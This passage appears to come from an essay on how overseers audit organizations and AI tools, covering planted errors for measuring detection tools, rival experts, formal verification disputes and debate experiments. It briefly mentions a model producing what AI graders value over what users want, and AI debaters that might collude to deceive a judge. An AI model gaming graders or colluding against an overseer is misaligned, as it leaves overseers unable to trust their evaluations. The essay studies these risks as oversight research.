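An overseer can test a tool by adding, say, 20 false claims to a report and counting how many the tool recognizes. If it recognizes 12, its recognition rate is about 60 percent, which the overseer can put into the audit formula. The overseer doesn't need to know how the tool works. But the estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than those of a more capable organization.

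An organization might also learn to write reports that the overseer's AI tools rate highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will value, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it suggests that an overseer should keep some of its tools secret and have people read some of the reports that the tools pass.

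### Experts with a reason to find flaws

An overseer does not have to find every flaw itself if other experts gain from exposing them. A rival can win customers, an insurer can avoid a bad risk, and someone suing the organization can win damages. The overseer then has to judge a specific criticism, which is usually easier than searching thousands of pages for a problem.

In software verification, anyone who relies on the words "formally verified" alone can miss limitations and gaps in the proofs. Succinct and a partner announced in October 2025 that they would formally verify the core parts of one of Succinct's products. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, examined what they had proved. The proofs established strong security properties for some parts of the product, but they had known limitations, and reviewers had recently found further gaps.

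A less friendly dispute concerned a cryptographic library that its maker also described as formally verified. Symbolic Software (2026), another company in the field, criticized the maker for doing too little to publicize a bug that had made the library produce wrong results. The bug was in a lower layer of the software, but Symbolic Software argued that this was no comfort to the affected users. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the library's maker had begun revising its documentation to state more precisely what its proofs guarantee. It is unclear whether the critique prompted the change.

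Opponents can also mislead an overseer, for example by exaggerating a flaw, and a nonexpert may not be able to tell which side is right. The debate game that Engels and colleagues studied tests this problem, since a weaker model has to judge between two others that argue for opposite answers. It is encouraging that judges improved as their general ability rose and that more capable debaters were no harder to judge. But the estimated success rate at a 400-point gap was about half, which is no better than picking a side at random.

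Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced AI debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Rival companies might do the same when their interests coincide. An overseer could reduce this risk by hearing from opponents with different interests. For example, a customer who has lost money has little reason to protect the industry, but may know less about the technology than a rival.

Insurers have a more direct reason to be accurate, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk and customers if they overestimate it. An insurer can price car accidents from millions of past claims, but it has no such record for a disaster that has never happened. If its policy pays at most $100 million, it also has little reason to care whether the disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Litigants can ask a court to force a company to hand over its records, but usually only after the company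 has harmed someone.

All these opponents need access to the evidence, and an organization may reasonably refuse to show its secrets to a rival. An assessor with no commercial interest could see more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes this role for US research centers that work mainly for the government and do not take money from AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency now both sets the standard for which models are powerful enough to need special treatment and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

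Such a center would have less reason than a rival to protect or attack a company, but also less reason to search hard. The overseer could pay it a bonus for each serious flaw it finds and a second expert confirms. That would reward effort, but it might also encourage the center to report many small, easily confirmed flaws instead of investigating the ones that are hardest to understand.
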